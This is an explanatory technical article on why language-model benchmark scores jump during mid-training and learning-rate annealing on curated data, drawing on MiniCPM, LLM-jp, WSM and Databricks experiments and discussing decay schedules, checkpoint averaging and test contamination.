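# Benchmark jumps from mid-training and annealing on curated data

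## What mid-training and annealing are, and what counts as a jump

Mid-training is a late, comparatively short stage of training a large language model. Developers keep the training task from earlier stages but shift the text towards mathematics, code, worked solutions and questions with answers. Test scores can rise very fast during this stage. Eguchi, Hosokawa and Nakayama (2025), of the Japanese open-model project LLM-jp, trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model further on about 50 billion tokens of such a mixture, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 14.86% to 51.25%. People compare models by such scores and extrapolate from them, so it matters whether the 36-point gain reflects better mathematical ability, a side effect of the training schedule, or practice with the test's format.

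### How training proceeds

A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model goes through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure scores it by the probability it gave to the token that really followed. For a passage of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and a lower loss means better prediction. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the loss.) The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. After each portion of text, the optimiser works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weights a little that way: w ← w − η·g, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. Practical optimisers rescale g, but η still sets the size of the move.

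A batch is the text used for one update of the model's weights. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters. In the model's first training phase, a batch held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and 3 million updates came to 6.3 trillion tokens. From time to time developers save the weights as a checkpoint, which they can test or train further. The data mixture is the share of each source in the batches. Developers can change it at any point in a run, and mid-training depends on that.

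### Two learning-rate schedules

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly towards good values but keeps them fluctuating around those values, while a low rate lets them settle, but slowly. Most developers therefore raise the rate during a brief warmup and lower it later. Annealing, in the strict sense, is this lowering of the rate towards zero at the end of a stage. "Decay" and "cooldown" mean much the same.

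For years the standard choice was the cosine schedule. After warmup, the rate at step t of a run of S steps is

η(t) = η_end + ½ (η_peak − η_end)(1 + cos(πt/S)).

On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate is at 85% of its peak after a quarter of the run, 50% halfway and 15% after three quarters. The planned length of the run therefore affects every step, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) calls this a hidden endpoint. At 0.5 trillion tokens, a run planned for 2 trillion still has a learning rate at 85% of the peak, whereas a run planned for 0.5 trillion would have brought it to zero. The two models are not comparable, although they have trained on the same amount of text. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, tested the effect of the planned length on a 36-million-parameter model at four training lengths, and each time the lowest loss came from the cosine curve that was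 as long as the run.

Their alternative was the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, then lowers it over a short final stretch. The shape of the decay varies. Liu and colleagues multiplied the peak rate by 1 − √u, where u is the completed fraction of the decay, so the rate halves in the first quarter of the decay.

Under this schedule, the loss stays rather high through the stable stretch and then drops steeply once the decay begins. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows this drop in a 210-million-parameter model whose decay took up the last fifth of training. Hu and colleagues noticed that the weights move less during the decay than before it, although the loss falls faster. A popular analogy compares the loss landscape to a river valley.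 While the learning rate is high, the weights make progress along the valley floor but also swing between its steep walls, which keeps the loss up. Lowering the rate damps the swings, and the progress from the stable stretch becomes visible in the loss.

It is less clear how long the decay has to be. Hu and colleagues found that decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was too few. In a small comparison in *IMU-1* (2026), a 20% decay matched the cosine schedule's training loss of 3.125, while a 10% decay ended at 3.234. The 10% run did worse than a run with no decay, which ended at 3.188, so these single runs are probably somewhat noisy. Liu and colleagues found that longer decays helped over the range they tried, but the decay took only 3.3% of the updates in the first phase of their real run.

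Warmup-stable-decay is useful for studying jumps because it lets developers branch from a run with little extra compute. They copy a checkpoint from the stable stretch and lower the learning rate on the copy alone while the main run continues. Liu and colleagues did this three times in the first phase of their 8-billion-parameter model, with branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The main run and its three short branches took about 6.7 trillion tokens in total, whereas three separate cosine runs to the same endpoints would have needed 12.6 trillion. Developers can also test data this way, by training two branches that start from identical weights, follow the same schedule and differ only in their mixture. Each branch takes a small fraction of the compute of a full run.

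### What developers put into the late stage

The term "mid-training" is still used loosely. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it as a stage between pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant) that keeps the next-token objective. They also found that developers use the term for quite different things, including adding long documents and adding more languages. They distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining, in which developers train a model further on a special domain without trying to preserve the old distribution of text.

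Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, published the full composition of one recent late-stage pool. Their two Loopie models first went through web text alone, from a filtered crawl. Then came a stage of about 1.26 trillion tokens with the following make-up, where "synthetic" means that a language model wrote or rewrote the text:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share | Contents |
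|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like data | 351 | 27.8% | Science, code and mathematics questions with solutions; questions from university texts; general questions in the style of MMLU |
| Specialised synthetic data | 277 | 21.9% | Scientific reasoning questions, advanced programming tasks, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics textbooks |
| Code | 262 | 20.7% | Source code from GitHub, questions and dialogues about code, rewritten and translated programs |
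| Synthetic web text | 197 | 15.6% | Rephrased web pages |
| Mathematics from the web | 126 | 10.0% | Only pages with a high quality score |
| Recent web text | 25 | 2.0% | New crawls, including text translated into English |
| Recent synthetic web text | 25 | 2.0% | Rephrased pages from new crawls |

General web text in its original form made up all of the first stage but only about 2% of the second. The share of question-and-answer material is larger than the first row shows, because the specialised and code sources also contain a good deal of it. Gao and colleagues call this stage annealing, but they kept the learning rate constant throughout, so the word refers only to the change in data.

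Most developers keep more of the old text, because a model that trains only on a new kind of data can lose what it learned from the old kind. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), code and mathematics each make up close to 20% of the mid-training data, and replayed pretraining text falls from 13% to 9% during the stage. Liu and colleagues used equal parts old and new data. The developers of OpenCoder, a code model, drew 84% of its mid-training data from the original pretraining distribution, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

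The size of the stage varies just as much. From token counts collected by Mo and colleagues, the late stage was 2% of the combined total for MiniCPM (20 billion tokens after 1 trillion), 9% for SmolLM2 and 14% for Qwen3 (5 trillion after 30 trillion). It was about 11% for LLM-jp-4. Loopie is at the high end with either 30% or 36%, because Gao and colleagues give two conflicting figures for its first stage, 3 trillion tokens and four passes over 570 billion. A rise "late in training" can therefore happen over a few billion tokens or several trillion.

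### The benchmarks

Four tests come up again and again in this literature.

- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. The test set has 1,319 of them, and only the final number counts.
- MATH has harder problems, from high-school competitions in algebra, geometry, number theory and similar fields.
- MMLU has about 14,000 test questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from law to astronomy.
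- HumanEval contains 164 short Python functions for the model to complete from a description. Automatic tests decide whether the code works.

A base model continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Evaluators therefore often use few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same style. Even then, a model that can do the calculation may get the question wrong because it rambles or puts the result somewhere the grading script doesn't check.

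Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and close to 0% on GSM8K and HumanEval, so a model that scores 27% on MMLU has shown almost no measurable knowledge, while one that scores 15% on GSM8K can solve some of the problems.

Questions with answer options can also be asked in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probability of each full answer as a continuation, usually with a correction for length. If the question is which planet is closest to the sun, the cloze format compares the probabilities of "Mercury" and "Venus", while the multiple-choice format compares those of "A" and "B", so the model must also match each letter to its option. A model that hasn't learned to do this can have the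 fact in its weights and still score near 25% on four-option questions.

### When a rise is a jump

A jump is a rise in a benchmark score over a short stretch of training that is much larger than the preceding trend implies. If a score had been gaining 4 percentage points per 100 billion tokens, another 50 billion should add about 2 points, and a gain far above that needs an explanation. Percentage points are the absolute difference between two accuracies. The LLM-jp model gained 36.4 points, which more than tripled its score. The definition has no sharp threshold, but a gain must at least exceed sampling error to count. With n questions and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 50% accuracy that is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on HumanEval, so a 4-point gain on HumanEval may be only sampling error.

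Scores from the stable phase of a warmup-stable-decay run are lower than the same weights would reach after a decay, so extending their trend is a poor way to forecast the finished model's scores. A better baseline is a run branched from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule but the old data.

Jumps are also uneven across tests, which an average over many benchmarks can hide. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave seven existing base models about 27 billion tokens of mid-training each. With the full mixture of mathematics, code and science, IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 model rose from 56.33% to 74.22% on GSM8K and from 10.20% to 20.02% on MATH. Its MMLU score hardly changed (62.56% to 62.98%), and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 5 points.

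### Five explanations

Learning-rate decay is the most ordinary explanation for a jump and the easiest to check. If it is the cause, scores should rise when the rate falls even if the data stay the same, and they should rise on many benchmarks at once, including ones unrelated to the new text. A jump at a constant learning rate, such as the LLM-jp jump on GSM8K, counts against this explanation.

The model may also have learned something from the new data, such as a method for multi-step problems or facts that were rare in the web text. If so, the gain should carry over to newly written questions and to other ways of asking. It should also grow, at least for a while, as relevant material is added. A good part of it should remain after post-training, even when compared with a model that had the same post-training but skipped the late stage.

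Easier access to an existing ability can produce the same rise in score. In this case, the earlier checkpoint could already solve the problems but seldom did so when prompted, perhaps because it did not write out its steps. If so, sampling many answers from that checkpoint should turn up correct solutions, better prompts should recover much of the gain, and identical post-training should close most of the gap between models with and without the late stage. Liu and colleagues report a result that fits the reverse case, in which a model loses access to an ability it still has. GSM8K accuracy rose sharply at the start of their mid-training, then declined, and recovered in post-training. They suspect that the model temporarily specialised to the new data mixture, and doubt that it lost any mathematical ability. Although this is a guess, the fall and recovery make it hard to read the score as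 a direct measure of skill.

Format familiarity is narrower. The model gets used to the form of the test, such as lettered options or a final line with the result, and the gain should shrink when the form changes. Typical signs would be a higher multiple-choice score with a flat cloze score, or a gap between two models that closes once both have had the same practice. Such practice often comes from test-task training, which uses data that resembles the benchmark's task but excludes its test questions. For example, the mid-training data in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include the training questions of GSM8K (0.1% of the mixture) and MATH (0.3%), which the makers of both benchmarks published for this purpose. The developers removed every document that shared a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test question. The mixture behind the LLM-jp result also contained the GSM8K training questions.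 Such practice can teach arithmetic as well as the format, so its presence in a mixture does not show which of the two raised the score.

Contamination means that the training data contains the test questions, verbatim or paraphrased. It should raise scores on those questions and have little or no effect on new ones of equal difficulty. Developers usually search for it by matching runs of words, as in the example above, but Tu and colleagues point out that this method misses questions reworded with synonyms. Finding no matches therefore makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

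Several of these causes usually operate in the same run. A single worked solution to a word problem may teach the model a method, prompt it to write out steps it could already perform, and end in the exact line that the grading script matches. Many developers also lower the learning rate in the same stage in which they change the data, which makes the causes harder to separate. Gao and colleagues kept Loopie's rate constant because they worried that a falling rate would weaken the influence of their best text. If they are right, the effect of the data depends on the learning-rate schedule. Developers can test this by training four branches from one checkpoint, using the old and the new data, each with a constant and with a falling rate. If the gain from changing both data and schedule differs from the sum of the two separate gains, there is no single correct way to divide the jump between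 them.

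## MiniCPM and LLM-jp: separating the data change from the learning-rate decay

Fully separating the data change from the learning-rate decay would take four branches, combining old or new data with a constant or decaying rate. MiniCPM and LLM-jp each cover half of this comparison. For MiniCPM, a pair of small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, Hu and colleagues lowered the rate in every branch and changed only the data. At LLM-jp, Eguchi and colleagues used the new data in every branch and changed the rate and the number of tokens. Neither group trained a branch on the old data at a constant rate, so evidence about the decay alone has to come from other work, mainly studies of the loss and of averaged checkpoints.

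### MiniCPM: one schedule, two kinds of data

The two MiniCPM models have 1.2 and 2.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Hu and colleagues trained them at a constant peak learning rate on about 1 trillion tokens, mostly web text and code from open datasets, and then lowered the rate exponentially. They report that the decay lasted 5,000 updates, or about 20 billion tokens. It may have been several times as long, however, because 5,000 updates is the half-life of the learning rate in their formula, and they list a total of 1.1 trillion training tokens for each model.

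During the decay, the MiniCPM team mixed the earlier pretraining text with public collections of chat and coding instructions and with their own material, such as programming exercises and school textbooks with questions. They added this data then because the loss falls fastest during the decay, and they wanted it to fall on the kind of text that users would later ask for. They also worried that a small collection would have to be repeated many times over a long, open-ended stable stage.

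The usual alternative was to save such material for supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model trains on requests with good answers. Hu and colleagues compared the two options in five runs, each of which included a learning-rate decay and ended with fine-tuning on the same kind of data. C-Eval and CMMLU test knowledge in Chinese, and MBPP is a set of short Python tasks.

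| Model | Data during the decay | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | Old only | 4 billion | 44.6 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 5.1 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
| 2.4B | Old and new | 4 billion | 50.9 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 42.3 | 5.4 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| 1.2B | Old only | 6 billion | 47.9 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 7.9 | 43.9 | 30.5 |
| 1.2B | Old only | 12 billion | 47.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 34.4 | 7.3 | 43.9 | 29.8 |
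| 1.2B | Old and new | 6 billion | 49.6 | 49.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.8 |

(The larger model starts lower on several tests because its runs branched from an intermediate checkpoint, while those of the smaller model branched from the end of the stable stage.)

At 2.4 billion parameters, the new data added 14.6 points on GSM8K, 12.6 on C-Eval and 6.3 on MMLU. The decay can't explain these gains, since both runs had it. Familiarity with questions and answers is also unlikely to explain all of the gains, because both runs were later trained on 4 billion tokens of such text. Simply seeing more instruction-like data doesn't explain them either, since doubling fine-tuning from 6 billion to 12 billion tokens in another comparison changed no score by more than 0.7 points.

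The smaller model's results show the risk of generalising from one test. Its scores rose by 8 points on C-Eval and by about 3 on MATH, but on GSM8K it ended 2.6 points below the run with 12 billion fine-tuning tokens. This gap may be sampling error, but the result still rules out a gain close to the 14.6 points that the same strategy brought at 2.4 billion parameters. The HumanEval difference (43.9 against 44.5) amounts to a single problem.

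Hu and colleagues concluded that developers should start specialising a model in the decay stage rather than wait for fine-tuning. That is reasonable, but the learning rate may explain part of the benefit. They fine-tuned the released models at roughly the learning rate reached at the end of the decay. If the comparison runs used the same setting, an instruction example moved the weights much further early in the decay than in fine-tuning. The advantage of adding instruction data during the decay would then come partly from larger updates, and a higher fine-tuning rate might recover some of it. The runs also add instruction data and other high-quality text together, so the results don't separate their effects.

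### The river-valley account of the loss drop

In both MiniCPM models, the loss on C4, a corpus of English web pages, dropped steeply once the learning rate began to fall. The new data are unlikely to be the main reason, since chat and school questions teach a model little about ordinary web pages, and the 36-million-parameter test models had shown a similar drop when only the schedule changed. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) developed the river-valley picture into a theory of this drop in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*.

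Their simplest example has only two weights and the loss

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y.

Here x is the distance from the valley floor, y is the distance travelled along it, and a large γ means steep walls. The loss falls slowly and steadily as y grows, and rises quickly as x moves away from zero.

An update at learning rate η moves y forward by η and pulls x back towards the floor by a fraction ηγ of its current distance. Each batch is only a sample of the text, however, so its gradient contains random noise, which pushes x sideways by an amount that also grows with η. After a while the pull and the pushes balance. The weights then keep bouncing at a typical height above the floor, and after k updates

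expected loss ≈ R(ηk) + c·η·σ²,

where R(s) is the loss on the floor at distance s, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is a constant that grows with the number of steep directions. Doubling the rate makes the weights advance twice as fast, but it also doubles the excess loss from bouncing. This is why a run at a high rate can look worse than a run at a low rate while it is really further along.

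When the decay begins, the second term shrinks with the learning rate, which produces most of the steep fall in loss. At a tenth of the peak rate, the excess is about a tenth of what it was. The weights keep moving along the floor, but more and more slowly, and the distance they still cover equals the sum of the remaining learning rates.

Wen and colleagues proved this under strong simplifications, assuming plain gradient descent, a straight floor, and noise only across the valley. They also tested it on a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained at a constant rate, saving checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens. They then computed the loss at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as expected if the checkpoints lie on opposite walls. In a second run, they lowered the rate over the same 5 billion tokens,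 and the loss fell all the way along the line from the weights before the decay to those after it.

Two observations from MiniCPM also fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues recorded every gradient of a 200-million-parameter model and found that, once the decay began, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, so the updates cancelled each other less. The loss of the 1.2-billion-parameter model also dropped sharply earlier in training, when they doubled its batch size from 2 to 4 million tokens. A larger batch averages out more noise, which should lower the excess loss much as a smaller learning rate does.

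Wen and colleagues suggest that the loss has this shape because some tokens are more predictable than others. The last word of a well-known fact is nearly certain, but many words could follow "I am", so the model has to learn a probability distribution there, which noise easily disturbs. They built an artificial language of cities and residents' names, in which almost all residents of some cities shared one name while other cities had many names. They then trained a small pretrained model on it with a constant learning rate and with a decaying one. Decay helped more for cities with many names (the rank correlation between a city's uncertainty and the gain was 0.39). For cities with almost only one name, the constant rate gave a slightly lower loss.

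If this carries over to real text, part of the loss drop comes from better-calibrated guesses where several continuations are possible. Such guesses matter little for a test like GSM8K, which counts only the final number. Wen and colleagues measured loss but no benchmark scores, so we cannot tell from their work how many points a decay adds. Their work does limit what a decay can explain, because without new data it can only reveal what the model has already learned from the old text and add a little further progress on that text. This should raise many scores moderately, and by a similar amount wherever in the stable stage a developer starts the decay. It does not explain why the score on one mathematics test would triple while most others barely move.

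### Checkpoint averaging as a measure of the decay's share

The valley picture also implies that developers can remove the bouncing without lowering the learning rate. If several checkpoints lie at random places on the walls, the average of their weights should lie nearer the floor. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training schedule that keeps the rate constant to the end and merges the last few checkpoints into the final model.

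The link between merging and decay is a short calculation. Let θ₀ be a starting checkpoint and gᵢ the change to the weights between checkpoints i − 1 and i, so that checkpoint j is θ₀ − g₁ − … − gⱼ. An average of k later checkpoints with weights cⱼ that sum to one is then

θ̂ = θ₀ − Σ wᵢgᵢ, with wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + c_k.

The earliest change is in every checkpoint being averaged, so it counts fully, while the latest is in only one. If four checkpoints are averaged equally, the four changes count for 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, which is a linear decay applied retroactively. Unequal averaging can imitate other decay curves. The match is only approximate, because a run with a real decay would have passed through different parameter values and computed different gradients.

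Tian and colleagues, mostly at Ant Group, tested this on Ling-mini, a model that uses 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion parameters for each token. They started decays of 100 billion tokens on ordinary pretraining data at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, and compared the results with merges of four checkpoints from a window of the same length. The merged models scored close to the decayed ones on benchmarks at every point. Merging checkpoints from within a decay did not improve scores further, which suggests that both methods remove the same noise.

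Their results also suggest roughly how large the effect on scores is. They compared a single constant-rate checkpoint with an average of 16 checkpoints from the last 80 billion tokens of the same run. Averaging raised the mathematics group from 55.07 to 57.07, code from 61.69 to 64.68, general knowledge from 67.47 to 69.46 and professional knowledge from 51.61 to 53.82, with no change in data and no further training. A learning-rate decay alone could therefore plausibly raise each group's score by 2 to 3 points in a model of this kind. Other models and single tests may gain more, particularly after training at a higher rate.

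### LLM-jp: one kind of data, with and without a decay

The new data in the LLM-jp experiment came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which had published the mid-training mixture of its OLMo 2 models, Dolmino Mix 1124. Eguchi and colleagues took two LLM-jp models with 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters, both already pretrained on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. They drew three samples from the mixture, nominally of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens:

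| Source | 50 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 47.6% | 49.0% | 50.6% |
| Mathematics | 20.5% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| FLAN, a collection of instruction-like data | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 7.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Academic papers | 5.8% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The 50-billion-token sample contains the whole mathematics part once, the 100-billion-token sample twice and the 300-billion-token sample four times. More than half of the mathematics part is TinyGSM-MIND, synthetic text built from problems in the style of GSM8K. It also includes GSM8K's own training questions. Ai2's table lists 17,600 GSM8K documents, including the test questions, but Eguchi and colleagues note that only the 14,900 documents in the training split were used for training.

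Eguchi and colleagues trained each of the two models twice on each sample, once lowering the learning rate linearly to zero from its value at the end of pretraining and once holding it at that value. They compared the resulting twelve runs by their average rank on twelve benchmarks.

For both models, a run with a fixed learning rate did best. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's best run used 300 billion tokens, raised GSM8K from 1.17% to 27.90%, and beat the decayed run on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. The 7.7-billion-parameter model's best run used 50 billion tokens and raised the score from 14.86% to 51.25%. The decayed run on the same 50 billion tokens reached 46.85%, a gain of about 32 points compared with about 36 at the fixed rate.

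These results show that a jump of this size can happen without a learning-rate decay. They don't show that a decay is harmful, because the gap of 4.4 points is small compared with the variation between runs. When Eguchi and colleagues repeated the best 7.7-billion-parameter configuration, the best of the repeated runs scored 53.53%, 2.3 points above the first result. The results also don't measure what a decay does in a run that has never had one. Both schedules began at the final learning rate of pretraining, and if pretraining had already lowered that rate, there was little bouncing left for a decay to remove.

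The longer runs of the larger model are harder to explain. With 300 billion tokens, GSM8K accuracy was 34.04% after a decay and 17.74% at the fixed rate. The longest fixed-rate run therefore lost nearly the whole gain, even though it had trained on four times as much mathematics as the short one. On the other benchmarks, sample size changed scores by less than 2%. The smaller model followed a different pattern, with its GSM8K score falling between 50 and 100 billion tokens and then rising above its 50-billion-token level at 300 billion.

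In the river-valley theory, the distance the weights travel is the sum of the learning rates. A linear decay to zero has half the average rate of a fixed schedule, so the four runs of the larger model correspond to 25, 50, 150 and 300 billion tokens at the full rate. Their GSM8K scores, in that order, are 46.85%, 51.25%, 34.04% and 17.74%. Accuracy would then rise quickly at the start of mid-training and decline as the model moved further towards the new mixture, and a decay would help in the long runs because it stopped the model earlier on this path. This is a guess from four runs, and the 300-billion-token sample also had a smaller share of mathematics and instruction-like data, but the later LLM-jp-4 run showed a similar rise and decline. Whatever the reason, changing from a fixed to a falling rate lowered the score by 4 points in the short runs and raised it by 16 in the long runs, so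 no single figure describes the effect of the decay, even for one model and one test.

Eguchi and colleagues also averaged the weights of separate runs with the same settings, a method called a model soup. The 7.7-billion-parameter soup reached 59.06% on GSM8K, 5.5 points above the best run in it, and beat that run on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. The smaller model gained 2.3 points on GSM8K, to 30.17%. The averaged runs used a fixed learning rate, so averaging plausibly removed the kind of bouncing that a decay removes. Even so, the new mixture and the extra training on it had already raised the larger model's GSM8K score from 14.86% to above 50%.

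The experiment lacks a run on the old data. Another 50 billion tokens of ordinary text would hardly have tripled a score that was 15% after all of pretraining, but nobody tested this on these checkpoints.

### When the decay weakens the new data

The decay can also reduce the effect of the data change. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate scales the whole gradient, both the useful part that points towards better predictions and the noise. The rate therefore acts as a weight on each piece of text, and a developer who saves the best text for the end of a decay gives it the lowest weight. Under the decay curve 1 − √u, for instance, the rate averages a third of its peak over the whole decay and only 14% of it over the second half.

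To test this, Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. An automatic classifier had scored every document for quality. They tried both random order and worst-to-best order with a constant learning rate, a warmup-stable-decay schedule and a cosine schedule. At a constant rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss than random order. With a decay, most of this advantage disappeared, and it shrank further as the decay became longer or ended at a lower rate.

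The loss comparison used high-scoring documents, which favours any run that finishes on such documents. The benchmark results are a fairer test and show the same pattern, though the differences are small. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sorting did not improve the average score on eight tests of knowledge and common sense, which went from 50.56 to 50.34. With a constant learning rate and the last six checkpoints averaged instead of a decay, sorting raised the score by about 1 point, from 49.94 to 50.95. On randomly ordered text, the decay still scored higher than checkpoint averaging.

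In a simplified model from the same paper, more data need not solve the problem. Suppose the examples, sorted by quality, move a weight ever closer to its ideal value, and the decay takes up the last tenth of the run. The decay then amounts to an average over that last tenth, including early examples that are still some way off target. Their error carries over into the final weight, and a longer run doesn't help because the last tenth grows with it. The error approaches zero if the decay takes up a smaller share of the run as the run gets longer, or if a short average of checkpoints replaces the decay.

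Luo and colleagues recommend letting the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak and averaging the last checkpoints to remove the remaining noise. With sorted data, this gave an average accuracy 1.64 points higher than randomly ordered data with the usual decay to nearly zero. The gain was 1.68 points in a two-stage setting that imitates mid-training, with 29 billion tokens of unfiltered web text followed by 5 billion tokens of better web text.

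It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary mid-training, in which developers change the mixture but don't sort the documents. The two-stage experiment included that case. With random order inside both stages, the model scored 47.49 with a decay and 47.71 with a constant rate and averaging, so the decay wasted almost nothing. Sorting only the second stage didn't help either (47.57 with a decay, 47.45 without). The constant rate brought a gain of 1.2 points only when Luo and colleagues sorted the first stage too. They suggest that this order lets the model forget harmful documents which had slipped through the cleaning. That may be right, but then the benefit doesn't come only from larger updates on the best text. Their tests also contain no mathematics or code, where the late-stage jumps are largest. (Training re-evaluation curves, which record how well a finished model predicts each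 batch of its own training text, approach the question of the best position for data from another side.)

Tian and colleagues compared the two schedules on a real change of data mixture and at a much larger scale. They started from a Ling-mini checkpoint that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and trained two branches on the same 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. They decayed the learning rate in one branch, and kept it constant in the other and merged that branch's checkpoints. The merged model averaged 63.95 over all benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the decayed one. It led by 1.3 points in mathematics, 0.7 in code and 2.6 in professional knowledge. After identical fine-tuning, the merged model still led overall, 64.07 to 62.90, but fell slightly behind in code.

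The two methods scored nearly the same on ordinary pretraining data, so merging's lead on the new mixture fits the view that a decay weakens late data. However, Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average score for each method, and with merging they could also choose among several window lengths, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. Their own calculation also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because a merged model discounts its latest updates too, down to a quarter in the example with four checkpoints. If merging does preserve more of the new data, the reason must be something the calculation leaves out, perhaps that each later update starts from weights that have already moved the full distance.

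The merged model scored better on the benchmarks than the decayed one, although its language-modelling loss was slightly higher (0.697 against 0.675). Ranking the two models with a law that predicts the loss after a decay would therefore have put the decayed model first, even if the law were accurate.

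## A 7B model at Databricks: changing only the data in the last fifth of training

The MiniCPM comparison measured the effect of new data after a learning-rate decay and a round of fine-tuning. In *Does your data spark joy?* (2024), Blakeney, Paul and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data. At the software company Databricks, they directly tested two base models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The runs shared their first 800 billion tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, and differed only in the data mixture for the last 200 billion tokens.

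Blakeney and colleagues wanted to compare training data using less compute. Small models score near chance on tests such as MMLU whatever they train on, so comparing mixtures at small scale often measures only noise. When Databricks checked its own test suite on five 3-billion-parameter models, none did better than guessing on MMLU. A 7-billion-parameter model does score above chance after enough training, but a full run for every candidate mixture would take a lot of compute, so the researchers branched off a single run near its end to compare the mixtures.

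### The two mixtures

Blakeney and colleagues use a method they call domain upsampling, which raises the share of small, specialised datasets near the end of training and reduces the share of general web text. Both of their web categories come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The domain-specific category consists of small datasets that cover particular fields or come from single high-quality sources such as Wikipedia, and it includes a lot of mathematics.

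| Source | Baseline mixture | Late mixture | Tokens in the last 200 billion, baseline | Tokens in the last 200 billion, late mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large web datasets, lightly filtered | 34.35% | 0% | 69 billion | 0 |
| Smaller web datasets, filtered more strictly | 36.70% | 30% | 73 billion | 60 billion |
| Domain-specific datasets | 7.17% | 35% | 14 billion | 70 billion |
| Code | 21.78% | 35% | 44 billion | 70 billion |

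The two runs therefore differ in about 82 billion tokens, or 8% of their training data. Repetition was not an issue, because even the upsampled run went through the domain-specific data less than once and the code about 1.1 times. However, the upsampled run saw about 127 billion domain-specific tokens in total, against 72 billion in the baseline, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing more of this data from the effect of seeing it later.

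The learning rate followed an inverse square root schedule, so it was proportional to 1/√t after t updates. On this schedule, the rate falls by only 11% between 800 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Blakeney and colleagues cite a schedule from image recognition research as the basis for theirs. That schedule also ends in a linear cooldown, but they don't mention whether theirs did. Either way, both runs used the same schedule.

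### Scores with 5% to 30% of training on the late mixture

Besides the 20% run, Blakeney and colleagues trained versions that switched to the late mixture for the last 5%, 10% or 30% of the trillion tokens. The table gives all the results. The categories in its lower half come from the Databricks test suite. The suite subtracts the score expected from random guessing and rescales the rest, so 30% on a four-option test becomes 6.7.

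| Test or category | Baseline | Last 5% | Last 10% | Last 20% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.69 | 40.20 | 43.19 | 42.59 | 41.78 |
| GSM8K | 14.71 | 16.98 | 20.47 | 22.97 | 24.56 |
| HumanEval | 17.23 | 18.50 | 20.39 | 23.40 | 24.17 |
| World knowledge | 41.77 | 43.52 | 44.72 | 44.19 | 43.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.02 | 41.23 | 43.35 | 45.45 | 42.50 |
| Common sense | 38.38 | 42.97 | 42.33 | 42.59 | 42.19 |
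| Symbolic problem solving | 16.28 | 18.50 | 19.55 | 20.23 | 20.44 |
| Language understanding | 61.52 | 61.05 | 60.41 | 60.08 | 60.35 |
| Average of the categories | 35.37 | 37.63 | 38.46 | 39.32 | 38.89 |

(HumanEval is the only test in a sixth category, programming.)

With the late mixture in the last 20% of training, the model gained 6.9 points on MMLU, 8.3 on GSM8K and 6.2 on HumanEval, but lost 1.4 in language understanding. By comparison, doubling training on the baseline mixture from 0.5 trillion to 1 trillion tokens raised the GSM8K score by only 4.6 points, from 10.16%. The 20% run also beat Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on twice as many tokens, on GSM8K and HumanEval, where Llama 2 scored 14.25% and 13.55%. It did not beat Llama 2's 45.51% on MMLU.

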